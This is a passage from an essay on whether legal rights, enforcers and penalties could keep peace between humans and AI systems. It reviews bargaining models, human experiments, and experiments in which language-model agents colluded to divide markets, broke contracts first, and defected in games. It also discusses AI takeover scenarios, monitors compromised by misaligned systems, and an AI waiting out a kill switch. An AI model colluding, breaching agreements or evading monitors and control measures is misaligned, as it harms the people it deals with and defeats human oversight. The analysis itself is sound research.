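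AI systems would still have to agree on how to share what they took. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, systems from different developers may bargain by different rules, with one insisting on the division that creates the most value and another on the most equal one. This might keep them from uniting against humans, but it could also make them fight each other, which would probably endanger people too.

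Copies of a single model could agree much more easily. If they shared the same goal, none would mind losing its property to another, so r would no longer deter them. Salib and Goldstein accept that private-law rights might no longer promote peace if an AI could easily coordinate with many copies of itself. This is one reason they would deny AI systems a right to reproduce.

Even a court that could enforce any division of wealth might not find one that satisfied every possible alliance. *Remarks on the Initiation of Costly Conflict* (Ray 2009) shows this for a society in which everyone has full information and promised payments are always made. Members of a small group fight harder because each would get a larger share of the spoils. In one version of the model, a group with 10 per cent of the population has a 25 per cent chance of beating everyone else. After the costs of fighting, war is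 worth about 15.6 per cent of society's wealth to such a group. Society can afford to pay one such group that much to keep the peace, but paying ten would take 156 per cent of its wealth.

AI systems could also be the police. Mohseni considers a population of AI systems in which those that keep more resources spread faster. Aligned systems leave humans a share, while misaligned ones leave nothing. Aligned systems that leave humans 10 per cent survive only if misaligned systems expect to lose more than 10 per cent of their resources to punishment.

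Suppose monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and confiscate 40 per cent of what those systems have. The expected loss is 20 per cent, so misaligned systems die out. But if the monitors come from the same population, some of them will be misaligned too, and the detection rate falls as misaligned systems spread. In this example, once more than half of the population is misaligned, the aligned systems die out. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

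Mohseni replies to Hanson and to Salib and Goldstein that law only moves the problem to the enforcer. Once humans have lost all leverage, the law can protect them only if an AI that cares about them enforces it, or if it is a constraint built into the AI itself. Either way, somebody has to get an AI's values right. This argument is persuasive for a world in which no AI needs anything from people. Before that point, enforcers can protect people out of self-interest, as they do in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model.

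### Whether rights make an AI too strong to govern

The rights to make contracts and own property would make AI systems richer, and a rich AI could buy the computing power, weapons or influence it needed to escape the courts. Salib and Goldstein examine this objection for each of their three levels of power. They think rights would change little for low-power systems, which humans can control anyway. An AI that needed only a bit more money to become dangerous would not belong in this group, since it could already get money by persuading people to help it. High-power systems could defeat humanity with almost no loss to themselves, so Salib and Goldstein think humans would die whether or not these systems had rights.

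Rights would increase the danger from a moderate-power system if it could use them to become much stronger, and then grew so strong that it neither feared a war nor gained anything from trade. Salib and Goldstein think reaching that point would take an extraordinarily powerful AI. It would need weapons that killed people quickly, left resources intact and gave nobody time to destroy what it wanted. They add that greater ability could remove some reasons for conflict. An AI short of energy, for instance, might help build fusion reactors instead of taking people's electricity.

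They conclude that rights would reduce the risk on balance, since in their model a moderate-power AI without rights attacks anyway. The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose such an AI would have a 50 per cent chance of winning an early war. Suppose also that, given rights, it would keep the peace unless it reached high power, and would then attack and be certain to win. If war without rights is certain, rights reduce the chance of human defeat as long as the AI is less than 50 per cent likely to reach high power. If war without rights is only 20 per cent likely, rights reduce that chance only if the AI is less than 10 per cent likely to reach high power.

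An AI might become very powerful even without rights, because companies would keep improving their systems. Only the amount by which rights raise that chance should count against granting them.

Mohseni is less confident that the incentives for peace would last, and uses a stricter test: whether humans would be at least as well off as before AI existed, which peace alone doesn't guarantee. If the AI doesn't care about humans, their leverage must exceed the share of resources they need. That leverage is the fraction of its output that the AI would lose without their help, plus the fraction they could destroy in a conflict.

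If that share is 10 per cent and each source of leverage is worth 6 per cent, an acceptable agreement is possible. If the AI then becomes ten times as productive and people can still destroy only as much as before, the second source shrinks to 0.6 per cent, and the total of 6.6 per cent is too little. Technology might also reduce people's needs by letting them live well on fewer resources, but Mohseni doubts this could go on forever, because people will always need some land, food and energy.

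Salib and Goldstein hope the duties they attach to rights would keep a moderate-power AI from becoming a high-power one. One variation on their ban on unsupervised self-improvement would forbid AI systems from getting better at tasks that people still do best. This would preserve the gains from trade, but people would go without whatever a better AI could have done for them.

Duties work only while a court can punish those who ignore them, so Salib and Goldstein also want humans to become stronger. Some campaigners have proposed a global "kill switch" that could shut down every copy of a dangerous AI. In the running matrix, the switch would need only a slightly better than 40 per cent chance of working to make attacking a peaceful opponent worse than keeping the peace, the same as a court that confiscates everything. Salib and Goldstein's system for destroying resources after a takeover could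 target the production of advanced AI chips. People can do most of their ordinary computing on other hardware, so losing that production would hurt an AI far more than it would hurt people.

Unlike fines, such defences could work after the courts had stopped functioning. But the problem of shifting power remains. An AI that expected to find a way around the switch next year could wait, and humans who suspected this would have reason to use the switch now.

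Some critics think we should expect the conditions under which rights increase risk. In their view, AI systems will keep getting stronger, people will have little to sell them, and property will speed up both changes. They would withhold rights until developers could show that an AI shared the values of at least some people. This rule is cautious, but it depends on checking an AI's values, and the argument for using law starts from the premise that this is difficult.

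In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues also argue for withholding rights from AI systems, because they consider the benefits of granting them ambiguous and the harms large and irreversible. They share Salib and Goldstein's worry that AI systems could soon outnumber people by copying themselves, and they see no reason to assume that more intelligent systems would treat people better. They would instead give every AI agent an identifier linking it to a legal entity under human oversight, and agents would refuse to do business with any agent without one.

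The main disagreement with Salib and Goldstein is over whether a legislature could revoke AI systems' property rights. Salib and Goldstein expect a failed takeover to unite people against AI systems, and it might well do so. But an AI that became rich peacefully would give people no clear reason to act until the shift in power was complete.

Another proposal from Hendrycks and colleagues could help with the loss of leverage. A state could give each citizen a unique key to a portion of its computing power, which only that citizen could activate or lease out. Citizens could then withhold computing power much as workers can withhold their labour. But Mohseni points out that if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several competing groups, they bid the price down until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. Citizens who leased out their keys separately could end up in this position.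 To have real power over an AI, they would have to withhold their keys together, which means agreeing beforehand, as Weingast's citizens must, on what would count as an abuse.

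## Experiments with people

Economists have tested several of the games from the earlier sections on people, usually students who play anonymously for small sums of money. In the mediation experiment, a rule that should have settled almost 90% of disputes settled just over half. Experiments on theft, punishment and broken promises have had similarly uneven results.

### Theft with and without a government

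Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, came close to testing whether an enforcer can make peace dominant. In each of 30 rounds, ten students at the University of Pittsburgh chose whether to produce goods or steal them. In three sessions, each producer chose how to divide their time between production and defence. In three others, an eleventh student acted as the government and set one level of defence for every producer. This student announced the level before the others chose whether to steal, and earned the same as a producer.

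In the last ten rounds, slightly more than seven players in ten were thieves when there was no government, compared with an average of 0.57 in ten when there was one.

All three governments discovered that they had to set defence at 80 per cent of producers' time. By Duffy and Kim's formulas, this made producing the dominant strategy. If everyone else produced, a player earned $1.20 by producing and 93 cents by stealing. If all nine others stole, a player earned 14 cents by producing and nothing by stealing.

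At 70 per cent, a lone thief would earn $2.26 and a producer $1.80. The governments tried this level eight times after finding the right one, hoping that people would keep producing and everyone would earn more. Between four and eight players turned to theft each time.

This is encouraging for the legal approach, because the same people stole as soon as stealing was profitable, which suggests that incentives rather than goodwill kept the peace. But the peace was expensive, since each player would have earned $6 a round if everyone had produced and nobody had needed defence.

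The experiment also left out the hardest problems with enforcers. The software carried out the government's decision automatically, no player could attack the government, and the government earned more only if producers did. *Competition or Collusion* describes an experiment in which armed elites provided the protection. They fought each other much more when they had greater access to peasants, and took more tribute when their access was limited.

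### Truces that nobody enforces

In *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, Smith, Skarbek and Wilson (2009) ran an experiment in which players had no government. Each of the 12 sessions lasted 40 minutes and involved six students from George Mason University. Players began with 19 to 29 units, depending on their quiz scores, and each unit earned about 4.6 cents a minute. They could turn units into weapons or defences, which earned nothing. An attacker with *o* weapons succeeded against a target with *d* defences with probability *o*/(*o* + *d*), and normally took one unit. Players could chat, but their promises were not binding.

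These rules made stealing very tempting. With 20 minutes left, a stolen unit would earn 92 cents for a thief who kept it. Keeping one weapon ready cost only about 1.5 cents in lost earnings per attack. A target would have needed about 60 units of defence to make such an attack unprofitable, and nobody started with even half that many.

A player with an average number of units could have made about $44 in complete peace. The actual average was $14.50.

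In half of the sessions, players could form groups that shared their defences and lent each other weapons. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that protective associations like these would eventually merge into one. In the experiment they often didn't, and in one session all six players joined the same group and went on robbing each other. On average, players kept 28 per cent of their units in productive use when they could form groups and 35 per cent when they couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant, though six sessions of each kind could easily be too few to detect a real effect. Players who could form groups used the words "they" and "them" more than five times as often as players who couldn't, and Smith and colleagues suspect that groups made players more likely to see each other as rivals.

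Results varied widely around these averages, even between sessions with identical rules. Of the six sessions without groups, two kept 61 and 88 per cent of units in productive use, while the other four kept 12 to 22 per cent. In both of the successful sessions, someone proposed a truce early and the others came to accept it. Either peace or war could last under the rules, much as in an assurance game, and the players' conversations seem to have affected which one they reached.

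Talking was not enough by itself, however. *An Experimental Investigation of Hobbesian Jungles* (2008), by Benjamin Powell and Bart Wilson, reported a similar experiment without chat. Smith and colleagues compared its eight sessions with their own six sessions that had chat but no groups, and found no significant difference in efficiency.

### Accepting the toss of a coin

*Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2013) examined how often people who lose a draw for a prize accept the result when nobody enforces it. The researchers paired 198 students at an American university, and each pair competed for 100 francs, worth $1, in each of 30 rounds.

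A coin toss first assigned the prize to one player. If both accepted the result, the round ended. If either refused, both spent money on a contest, and each player's chance of winning was their share of the total spending. Self-interested players would spend 25 each, for an average net gain of 25 each. A loser who accepts the toss gets nothing, so standard theory predicts every loser will refuse.

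Some pairs always saw the toss, while in others both players had to ask for it. In a third version, both had to ask and each paid 5 francs. The results for rounds 5 to 29 were as follows:

| | Automatic toss | Optional toss, free | Optional toss, 5 francs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rounds in which the pair saw the toss** | 100% | 71% | 26% |
| **Losers who accepted the result** | 58% | 61% | 78% |
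| **Rounds settled without a contest** | 54% | 41% | 20% |
| **Average payoff per player, in francs** | 37 | 36 | 34 |

Most losers accepted the result even though it cost them money in that round. They may have been thinking about later rounds, since they kept the same partner throughout. Peace is worth 50 a round on average and fighting is worth 25, so a loser who gives up 25 now recovers it in one extra round of peace. But the players knew which round would be the last, so by backward induction the agreement should have collapsed from the start, yet in many pairs it survived for most of the game.

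Losers who had paid for the toss were more likely to accept the result. Kimbrough and colleagues think that paying signalled a willingness to cooperate, like the costly signals discussed earlier. The fee may also have kept away players who would have refused to accept a loss. But it made peace less common overall because so few pairs paid it. A voluntary court could similarly have a high compliance rate but do little to reduce conflict, because the people most likely to fight would never go there.

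### Choosing to live under sanctions

In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach tested whether people avoid a community in which others can punish them. The 84 participants played in groups of 12 for 30 rounds. In each round, they chose between a community with sanctions and one without, then decided how many of their 20 tokens to put into their community's fund. The experimenters multiplied each fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among that community's members.

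In a community of 12, a member who contributed a token got only 0.13 tokens back, so keeping everything was the dominant strategy. In the community with sanctions, however, members saw what the others had contributed and could then spend tokens to reward or punish them. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target.

A member of a community of 12 who contributes nothing gains about 17 tokens. If the others respond by spending six tokens on punishment, that member loses 18. Anyone who expects this punishment does best to contribute everything, whatever the others contribute. But punishing costs the punisher tokens while the whole community benefits, so selfish players would leave it to somebody else.

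Enough people punished anyway for the community with sanctions to become the more profitable one. In the first round, only 37 per cent chose it, and they earned 39 tokens on average while everyone else earned 44. In the last round, 93 per cent chose it. They contributed 19 of their 20 tokens and earned 51, while the few others contributed 3 and earned 42.

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 participants in seven European countries. They set three criteria in advance: most people had to choose sanctions by the end, and those people had to contribute more and earn more than the others. Five of the seven laboratories met all three. In Oxford, only 64 per cent chose sanctions in the last round. In Oxford and Warsaw, people who chose sanctions did not earn significantly more than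 those who didn't.

In the first round, members of every community with sanctions earned less than everyone else, 33 to 36 tokens compared with about 44. A new legal system might also cause early losses, because it has to punish people before they learn to expect punishment, and some may leave before the benefits arrive.

### Punishing the wrong people

The software in these experiments shuffled the list of players every round, which made revenge difficult because nobody could follow a particular player from one round to the next. In *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games* (2008), Nikos Nikiforakis let players punish whoever had punished them. About a quarter of punishments led to retaliation. Cooperative players became less willing to punish, and these groups earned less than groups that couldn't punish.

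People also punish those who have done nothing wrong. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter compared players in 16 cities in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). Some players punished others who had contributed at least as much as they had. In a few cities, they punished these players about as heavily as those who contributed too little, so contributing did not protect a player from punishment. Such punishment was more common in countries with a weak rule of law.

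Both problems make peace less rewarding relative to aggression. In the notation of the earlier sections, retaliation lowers the expected penalty F, and punishing the innocent lowers R, the payoff from mutual peace. A court with clear rules and a monopoly on punishment should do better than a crowd on both counts. But it has to be strong enough that those it punishes can't retaliate, and a court that tries to punish a powerful AI may not be.

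### Land disputes in Liberia

Real disputes involve higher stakes and people who have to go on living near each other. After Liberia's civil wars, many families returned to find others using their land, and few could rely on the police or courts. In 2009 and 2010, the United Nations refugee agency and a Liberian organization, the Justice and Peace Commission, taught villagers to negotiate, mediate and control their anger. The training encouraged agreements that no court enforced. It took eight days, spread over about two months, and reached more than 12,000 people.

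*How to Promote Order and Property Rights under Weak Rule of Law?* (Blattman, Hartman and Blair, 2014) reports a randomized experiment on the programme, which reached 86 of 246 towns and about 15 per cent of the adults in those 86. After a year, these towns had resolved more of their land disputes and had less violence than the others. About two years later, the researchers surveyed 4,011 residents of 204 communities. *Engineering Informal Institutions* (Hartman, Blair and Blattman, 2018) reports both sets of results. By its later calculations, most of the first-year reductions in violence were not statistically significant.

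After three years the effect was clearer. Land disputes were about as common in trained communities as elsewhere, but fewer of them involved threats, damage to property or violence. The share was 48 per cent in communities without the training, and the training reduced it by 19 percentage points. The reduction in physical violence alone was smaller and not statistically significant.

The programme also had unwanted effects. After one year, community leaders' reports of witch hunts were 2.3 percentage points higher in trained communities than in untrained ones, where the rate was 1.5 per cent. Hartman and colleagues had feared that teaching people to settle matters themselves would encourage them to punish each other outside the law. By the third year the difference in reported witch hunts had disappeared, though violent strikes and protests may have become slightly more common.

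A more lasting problem was that residents of trained communities felt less secure in their land rights on average. The decline was concentrated among people unrelated to the town chief, while the chief's relatives felt about as secure as before. Hartman and colleagues had planned to look for such differences but had not specified this comparison in advance, so they advise some caution about it. Still, the result fits Hadfield and Weingast's example, in which the buyers have no reason to protect the peasant. Better ways to settle disputes may help powerful people most if those people still control the outcome.

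The programme cost $1.2 million. The researchers estimated that this was about $946 for each act of violence or property destruction it prevented. The average annual income in Liberia was less than half of that $946.

All the measurements came from residents and leaders, who might have given the answers they learned in training. Hartman and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, because trained residents did not give the approved answers to most questions about how to handle disputes. They differed mainly on how people should manage their emotions, and even that difference was small.

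### Players who kept attacking

Most of these institutions reduced conflict on average, but some people still chose it. The main exception was the government in Duffy and Kim's experiment, which almost eliminated theft when it made producing the dominant strategy. With the other institutions, the outcome depended partly on how participants could respond to people who refused to cooperate.

In one of Smith and colleagues' two peaceful sessions, a player warned that "if someone gets greedy everyone else will just steal from them", and nobody attacked again. In the other, one player broke the truce by stealing a unit. The victim took one back, and the truce held for the rest of the session. Retaliation worked because the players who might attack had something to lose.

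The players failed to make peace in a session where one of them refused to join a truce and hardly responded to messages. The others discussed making peace without the holdout and later pleaded for cooperation, but they never stopped the attacks. Players in that session kept only 15 per cent of their units in productive use. Nobody in the experiment started with more than about a fifth of all the units, so the others could probably have overpowered the holdout if they had organized themselves.

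In a session with groups, five players eventually pooled their defences against the sixth. This contained the attacker, who kept attacking but could no longer get through. Containment required the five to be much stronger together than the attacker, and most of the damage happened before they united.

The coin-toss experiment offered no such protection. In all 25 rounds that Kimbrough and colleagues analysed, one pair asked to see the toss but never settled by it. A cooperative player in such a pair couldn't find a new partner or call for help. In Gürerk and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people who disliked sanctions could move to the other community, where they could no longer take advantage of those who had stayed. Humans and AI systems that use the same land, energy and computer networks would be harder to separate in this way.

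### From students to agents with alien goals

Participants in these experiments didn't know each other's names or exact motives, but they could safely assume that nearly everyone wanted money and that many also cared about fairness. In one of Smith and colleagues' sessions, players voluntarily returned units they had stolen. In another, somebody gave units to two players who had lost almost everything, which let them continue. An agent with alien goals might not care about money or fairness, and might not return or give away units.

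Much of the enforcement also depended on human motives. In the last round of Gürerk and colleagues' experiment, nobody could gain tokens by punishing, yet members of the community with sanctions still contributed nearly everything. They presumably expected others to be angry enough to punish them if they contributed less. Players who cared only about tokens, and knew this about each other, would have expected no punishment and contributed nothing.

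Duffy and Kim's result depends less on human kindness, because producing also paid best for a selfish player. But it still depends on what the player wants. When defence is at 80 per cent, a lone thief gives up 27 cents and costs the other nine players about 93 cents in total. A player willing to give up more than about 0.29 cents for each cent the others lose would therefore steal. Few students seem to have been that spiteful, but the experiment can't show how common such preferences would be among other kinds of agent.

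The players were also similar in strength. None could copy themselves, grow ten times stronger during the session or permanently eliminate everyone else. When a truce failed, the players lost only money, so an institution that worked in most sessions was a success. If an agent could disempower humanity, a single failure might allow it to do so.

Even in the experiments without a government, the laboratory acted as an enforcer. Smith and colleagues told players that anyone who revealed their name or made threats would have to leave and forfeit their earnings. Players could steal each other's units, but not the money those units had already earned, and they couldn't take over the software. They had no way to fight the laboratory, which was far stronger than any of them.

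## Experiments with AI agents under enforced rules

Students in laboratory experiments have a sense of fairness and sometimes get angry at people who cheat. A program trained by reinforcement learning has neither response. It tries out actions and learns to repeat those that earn the most reward, so if an institution stops such programs from exploiting each other, it must be working through incentives.

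### Contracts that nobody can break

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, added contracts to games between agents of this kind. Before play starts, one agent proposes a contract that will transfer reward between the agents depending on what they do. It takes effect only if everyone accepts. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and its victim gets −3. A contract that makes a defector pay the other agent 1.5 changes the payoffs to these:

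| | Agent B defects | Agent B cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A defects** | −2, −2 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **Agent A cooperates** | −1.5, −1.5 | −1, −1 |

Cooperating is now dominant. Any payment above 1 would be enough, since the same money penalizes the defector and compensates the victim.

Their main theorem applies to games of any length in which every agent can see the full state of play. It assumes that only one agent proposes contracts, and that contracts can attach payments to any action in any situation, up to the most an agent could earn in the whole game. Under these assumptions, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the agents the largest possible total reward. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if each player's strategy is also its best choice from every later point in the game, which rules out threats that a player wouldn't carry out. The theorem is stronger than a proof that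 cooperation is one equilibrium among several, because it rules out any subgame-perfect equilibrium with a lower total reward.

The proof relies on the proposer's self-interest. Other agents reject any contract that leaves them worse off than no contract, so the proposer can get at most the largest possible total payoff minus what the others would get without a contract. It gets that much only if everyone follows the best joint plan, so it proposes that plan, with payments large enough to make breaking it unprofitable. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the proposer can charge the other agent 1 for signing. The proposer then gets 0 and the other agent gets −2, the same as without a contract. This result is efficient but hardly fair. The guarantee fails if more than one agent can make proposals.

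Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents on five games, running each set-up five times. In one game, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if somebody clears waste from a river, and clearing waste earns nothing. In another, slow cars hold up an ambulance. The ambulance loses 100 points for each moment of delay, while each car loses only 1, so the ambulance has good reason to give the cars points to let it through.

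With contracts, agents reached the highest possible total reward in the prisoner's dilemma at all three group sizes. Agents that trained separately, or could only give each other gifts, did much worse. In the river game with four or eight agents, ordinary training with contracts fell short because the agents had to learn which contracts to propose before they knew how others would respond. Training them first on randomly chosen contracts largely solved this. In nearly all the more complex games, agents trained this way did at least as well as a single controller trained to run every agent.

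Contracts in these experiments changed the agents' rewards directly, so no agent could break one. This is equivalent to a court that notices every breach and always collects. The experimenters also designed each type of contract by hand, and the agents chose only a single number, such as the payment for each piece of waste. Yocum and colleagues applied the method to the video game Minecraft in 2023, with similar limits. More recent experiments use language models, which can read rules and negotiate terms in ordinary words.

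### Public rules and automatic fines

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes governing groups of AI agents from outside, whatever their developers trained them to want. People follow rules partly out of conscience or concern for their reputation. Pierucci and colleagues think AI systems may lack reliable versions of these motives, so the proposal relies entirely on explicit penalties.

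The system has a public file called the manifest, which sets out the rules, the standings an agent can have (such as active, warned, fined or suspended) and what moves it from one standing to another. A monitoring program, the Oracle, checks the agents' visible behaviour for evidence of violations. Another program, the Controller, imposes the consequences and can do only what the manifest allows. It records each step in a log whose entries nobody can delete. The manifest also gives offenders a way back to good standing, so they have a reason to start complying.

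Pierucci and colleagues argue that such rules are easier to check than the agents themselves. Checking 100 agents would mean examining each one and also all 4,950 pairs, because two agents that are harmless separately might collude. The rules need checking only once, however many agents there are. But that check must confirm that the penalties exceed what an agent could gain by breaking the rules, which depends on what the agents want. The gain may also rise as more agents become available to collude with.

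They also write that a well-designed institution makes compliance each agent's dominant strategy. Their derivation shows only that compliance is a Nash equilibrium, because they set the penalty to exceed what an agent could gain by breaking the rules alone, not what it could gain by joining other rule-breakers.

In a companion paper with the same main title, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the system on language models acting as rival firms. They built on a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which such models divided a market without being told to. Two firms sell the same two products and choose how much of each to make in each round. Prices fall as total output rises. The firms can't communicate, but they see past prices, quantities and profits. If each firm leaves one product mostly to the other, both can charge more.

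All the firms were instructed to maximize their long-run profit, and some had no other rules. Others received a written ban on colluding, dividing the market and restricting output. A third group faced the Oracle and the Controller, which could warn a firm, fine it 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profit, and suspend it from the market. The researchers paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with themselves and with one another, and ran each of the six pairings 15 times under each set of rules.

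The collusion score, from 0 to 4, measured how much more the firms specialized, and how much more one firm dominated each product, than in the competitive equilibrium.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average collusion score** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| **Runs with strong or severe collusion** | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| **Runs with severe collusion** | 50% | 44% | 6% |
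| **Average total profit** | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement reduced the collusion score in all six pairings. The written ban had inconsistent effects. It lowered the score from 3.20 to 2.40 for two copies of Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for two copies of GPT-5 Mini.

The threat of punishment alone was seldom enough. The Controller took action at least once in 81 of the 90 runs with enforced rules, and it imposed 427 fines in all. The firms seem more likely to have learned from punishment than to have worked out from the rules that collusion would be unprofitable.

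The table may overstate what the fines achieved, for two reasons. First, the Oracle checked for specialization and market concentration, which the collusion score also measures, so firms could improve their score by avoiding whatever triggered a fine. Severe collusion nearly disappeared, but profits fell by only 16 per cent, and the fines probably account for part of that drop, so buyers may have gained less than the scores suggest. Second, the firms under enforced rules received a notice every round that reported their standing and advised them to diversify. No firms received these notices without the fines, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the penalties from that of regular, specific advice.

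### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to change a game other than fines from a central authority, using the same models and games for each. They tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, in every possible combination, and collected more than 50,000 decisions. The games included the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, the kind of shared-fund game Gürerk and colleagues used.

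Under repetition, the same players had an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 3. Players who always cooperate with each other therefore earn an average of 10 each over the whole game. A player who defects from the first round on, against a partner who then never cooperates again, earns an average of 7. Under reputation, players changed partners every round but could see their new partner's record. Under the contract rule, the models proposed payments for particular actions, voted on the proposals and could then accept or reject the winning proposal.

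The remaining option was a mediator to whom players could delegate their decision. A mediator could, for instance, cooperate for its clients if every player had signed up and defect for them otherwise. In the running matrix, two clients of such a mediator would get 3000 each. If only one party signed up, the mediator would attack for it, so that party would do as well as if it had attacked on its own. Signing up is therefore weakly dominant, but it isn't a peaceful strategy, because it commits the client to attacking anyone who doesn't sign up.

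The results below are average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The right-hand column shows the average payoffs if users keep switching to whichever models earn the most. Tewolde and colleagues could not calculate this for reputation.

| | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| **Single game, no institution** | 7 | 2 |
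| **Repetition** | 59 | 99 |
| **Reputation, partner's own record** | 32 | – |
| **Reputation, with records of past partners too** | 23 | – |
| **Mediator** | 70 | 100 |
| **Contracts** | 80 | 100 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium under each of these arrangements if the game is likely enough to continue and, for reputation, if players can see the longer records. Everyone defecting is also an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't predict which arrangement will work best. The large differences in the table come from how the models played.

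Reputation did badly because a good record brought no reward. Surprisingly, the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. This is discouraging for the hope that AI systems will keep each other honest by sharing reports of past behavior.

In a stag hunt, or assurance game, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to choose the better equilibrium without an institution. The institutions mostly solved this, but GPT-4o and a small Qwen model still had trouble under contracts, perhaps because the negotiations complicated a simple game.

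### When better reasoning means less cooperation

Two earlier studies found that models trained to reason at length before answering were less cooperative than other models. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from several families, including Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) found that reasoning models tended to become free-riders in public goods games.

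Tewolde and colleagues found that the newer models without reasoning also defected when they played a single game with no institution. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Defecting earns the most points in such games, and the experimenters had told the models to earn points, so the newer models followed their instructions better.

The same ability helped once there was an institution. GPT-4o earned the least with mediators and contracts, partly because it often failed to use a mediator even when that was clearly its best option. The stronger models usually said they cooperated to earn more for themselves. This supports the idea that institutions can restrain capable, selfish agents, as long as they make cooperation the more rewarding choice. It also means that a weak institution might have seemed adequate with older models, which sometimes cooperated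 for no strategic reason.

### Promises with and without enforcement

The contracts in *CoopEval* always took effect once the players accepted them. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) examined what enforcement adds to a promise. Two copies of a model cross a small board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each step. Each copy's chips are mostly one colour, so the two often need to promise to give up chips for some of each other's steps. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 80 boards.

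Without a contract, players broke 32 per cent of their promises on average, ranging from 1 per cent for Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for a small Qwen model. In another version, players could agree on a contract that software carried out automatically, and a player with too few chips to honour it lost all its points. These contracts raised the players' combined score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum.

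A contract in ordinary language was less successful. Before each move, another model read the whole negotiation and decided whether the agreement covered that move. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 79 per cent of the time with the automatic contract, 61 per cent with no contract and 46 per cent with the ordinary-language contract. The ordinary-language contracts covered about as many squares as the automatic ones, but players who had them made fewer additional trades. These players often reasoned that the contract already gave them what they needed, but it usually didn't.

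On some boards, one player could finish alone while the other needed help. Automatic contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68 per cent and did not significantly change the stronger player's. The stronger players signed anyway, and often agreed to an equal exchange. An AI that was better at bargaining would probably demand more or refuse to sign, so these results may overstate how well contracts would protect people from a stronger party.

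In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) removed all enforcement and used much stronger models. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol played either a caterer or a customer under an 11-week contract, with payments and deliveries in alternate weeks. In the main tests, the other party was a program that kept the contract unless the model broke it first.

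As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract without provocation in 90 per cent of games, usually by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived. By then it had no future deliveries to lose, as in the repeated games with a known last round. It earned only about 6 per cent more than a program that honoured its contracts. As caterers, Gemini 3.6 Flash broke 16 per cent of contracts, GPT-5.6 Sol 29 per cent and Claude Opus 5 42 per cent. Making the contracts easier to fulfil didn't help. One Claude caterer delivered on time until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients, and then stopped.

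Breaches fell sharply, to between 3 and 13 per cent of games, when the researchers added a few words to the prompt telling the models either not to break a contract first or that they would deal with the other party again. By contrast, the written ban on collusion in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment barely affected the firms. One possible reason is that a missed payment is clearly a breach, whereas a firm can drift into dividing a market just by making more of whatever it produces most cheaply. The models in the contract experiment were also newer and more capable.

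Written instructions can sometimes restrain a model even when no penalty backs them. The model obeys because its developer trained it to follow instructions. Its compliance also depends on whoever writes the prompt. Sajja and colleagues found that the models earned less when they kept their contracts, so a user who cared only about profit would have a reason to leave the instruction out.

### Known goals and an enforcer out of reach

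None of these experiments tested agents with unknown values. The researchers who used reinforcement learning chose the reward, and those who used language models told them to maximize profit or points. Tewolde and colleagues explicitly assume that the points capture everything an agent cares about. A fine of 100 per cent of profit is severe for a firm that wants profit, but a firm that cared most about ruining its rival might be willing to pay it. To test the legal approach properly, researchers would have to set the penalties without knowing what the agents wanted.

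Even when an agent's goal was known, its behaviour wasn't fully predictable. GPT-4o sometimes recognized that one action was best whatever the others did, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". A penalty that would deter a perfectly rational agent might not deter one that makes this kind of mistake.

The agents also had no way to attack the enforcer. The firms could submit only production figures and notes to themselves, and the players on the coloured board could only talk, trade and move. None of them could delete the log, disable the Oracle or take the fines back. The experiments are therefore good evidence about fraud, cheating and collusion under a working legal system, but they provide little evidence about an agent that might overthrow it.

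Monitoring never lapsed in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment either. The Oracle examined every round, and notices reminded the firms of this. Suppose a firm earns 100 a round by competing and 125 by colluding, and each round of collusion risks a single fine. A 35 per cent fine is then about 44, which deters the firm only if the chance of detection is above 57 per cent. With a 100 per cent fine, the chance must be above 20 per cent. The researchers didn't vary the chance of detection, so nobody knows whether the models would have noticed and exploited a gap in the monitoring. Switching off the Oracle halfway through some runs, with and without telling the firms, would have been a simple test.

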